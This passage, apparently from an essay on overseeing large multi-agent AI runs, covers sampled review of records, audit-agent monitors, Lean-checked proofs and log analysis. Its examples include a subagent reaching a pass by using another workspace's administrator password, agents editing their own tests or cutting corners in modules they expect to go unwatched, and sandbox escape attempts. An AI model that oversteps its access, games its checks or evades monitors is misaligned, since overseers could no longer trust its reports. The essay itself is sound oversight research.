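After that, the overseer can focus on the records where a fault would do the most damage. Suppose 12 of the 40 modules move money, and three of the four bad records are among them. An overseer who reads eight of those 12 and two of the other 28 has less than a 2% chance of missing all four, compared with 30% for ten records picked at random from all 40. But if all four bad records are among the other 28, the chance of missing them rises to 73%. Agents that know which modules get the most attention can also take shortcuts in the others. The random part of the sample protects against both problems,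 so it shouldn't be too small.

Limiting what agents can do can reduce how much reviewers have to read. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing after the run, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting the task, constraints and permissions beforehand. It presents all three as necessary but limited. For the payments test, making the test files read-only would be useful steering, because nobody would then have to search 40 histories for a subagent that edited its own test.

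### Audit agents

Another way to save human time is to have small AI models read the records while the agents work. Gupta's design has five steps:

1. The operator writes a specification of the agent's goal, the actions it must not take and the situations that need extra checks.
2. A layer between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for every call and adds it to a log.
3. Several audit agents read the log. Some apply fixed rules, some look for statistical signs of misconduct, and some compare the agent's explanations with the specification.
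4. The system combines their judgments into a score. If the score falls too low, the agent has to explain its action, and the explanation goes into the log as well.
5. A controller can block the agent's tools, pause it or put it into a safe mode.

In the payments run, a fixed rule could flag subagent 22 as soon as it used a password from another workspace. The overseer would learn of this before the release, without reading the records.

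Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, with agents built on small models. The system detected violations after 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for simple log monitoring. That is a 45% improvement, but the paper's text gives it as 12.4%. The text also gives a false alarm rate below 7%, while the table of results shows 9%. Neither the text nor the table gives the share of violations the system missed, which an overseer would need to know before relying on it.

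If the 9% false-alarm rate applied to each record, 9,900 clean records would produce about 890 false alarms. The fixed rules are the most promising part of the design because they need no judgment and the overseer can see why a rule raised an alarm. The models are more useful for deciding which records a person should read first than for clearing the rest.

### Checking the result itself

Sometimes the overseer can ignore the records and check what the agents produced. The clearest case is the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which Martin and colleagues gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 steps toward it. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so the grader that checked each submission did not have to rely on helpers' reports.

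Checking the proof in Lean takes far less work than reading the agents' output. The 1,000 agents used about 2 billion output tokens, a third of the roughly 6 billion from an earlier run with dozens of agents and a researcher directing them. One person would need about 50 years of full-time work to read 2 billion tokens. To trust the theorem, a mathematician instead has to trust Lean, read the final statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof contains no unproved assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the earlier proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps.

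A valid proof doesn't show how the agents behaved while producing it. Lean would not detect an agent that proved its statement correctly but also tried to break out of its sandbox. Anthropic therefore still had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor review every action.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, usually because nobody can state exactly what a correct result is. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but a complete specification of a payments program would have to cover refunds, currencies, outages and fraud, and someone would have to check that the specification itself was right. No such specification exists for a market analysis or legal advice. In other cases, a mistake becomes apparent only after the damage is done, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account.

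A lot of software falls between these extremes. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, over nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000. Anyone can check that the compiler builds the Linux kernel on three types of processor. This is strong evidence that it works, since Linux is large and complicated, but it doesn't show that the compiler handles every other program correctly.

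The payments tests are a weaker check of the same type. The overseer could rerun all 40 and find the three failures without opening a transcript, and module 26 would either finish or fail to finish again. For most test suites, this takes far less work than reading the transcripts. But rerunning the tests doesn't show whether they are any good or whether a subagent did anything else it shouldn't have.

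### The case for reading logs routinely

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that correct results are not enough, even where someone can check them. The paper is about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare agents, which usually record only whether an agent passed. Only the log can show whether the agent found the answer online, failed because a tool was broken, or passed after doing something dangerous.

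The researchers' main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They read logs and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. When these tasks were removed, the average rate at which 13 models passed a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average rate on the removed tasks must have been less than 2%, so removing them was bound to roughly double the score. The result therefore depends on whether those tasks were faulty, which the researchers checked by hand.

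Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often. Both models are old, but agents with similar results could also behave differently in the payments run. Subagents 8 and 22 both reported a pass, and only the log shows that subagent 22 used an administrator's password to get it.

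Kirgis and colleagues also respond to the objection that log analysis is expensive and relies on fallible AI judges. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the agent's task, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from paying for extra runs. They recommend deciding first what the analysis is for, making sure the log includes everything the judge needs, and checking the judge's labels against human labels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose of the analysis, and uses log analysis to check whether a set of 40 hacking challenges worked as intended.

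Their reply is convincing for narrow questions. For rare events such as a deleted database, they advise evaluators to focus on not missing any, because a person can easily sort out the false alarms. That works when a search for a particular command returns a handful of matches, but not when a model with a 5% false-alarm rate reads 10,000 records. The July 2026 investigators had to ask broad questions, such as whether agents had deceived anyone, and got more analysis than they could read. The overseer of the payments run can start with narrower questions. To find out whether any subagent used a password outside its assignment, a program needs only the list of passwords each one was given and the log of its tool calls.
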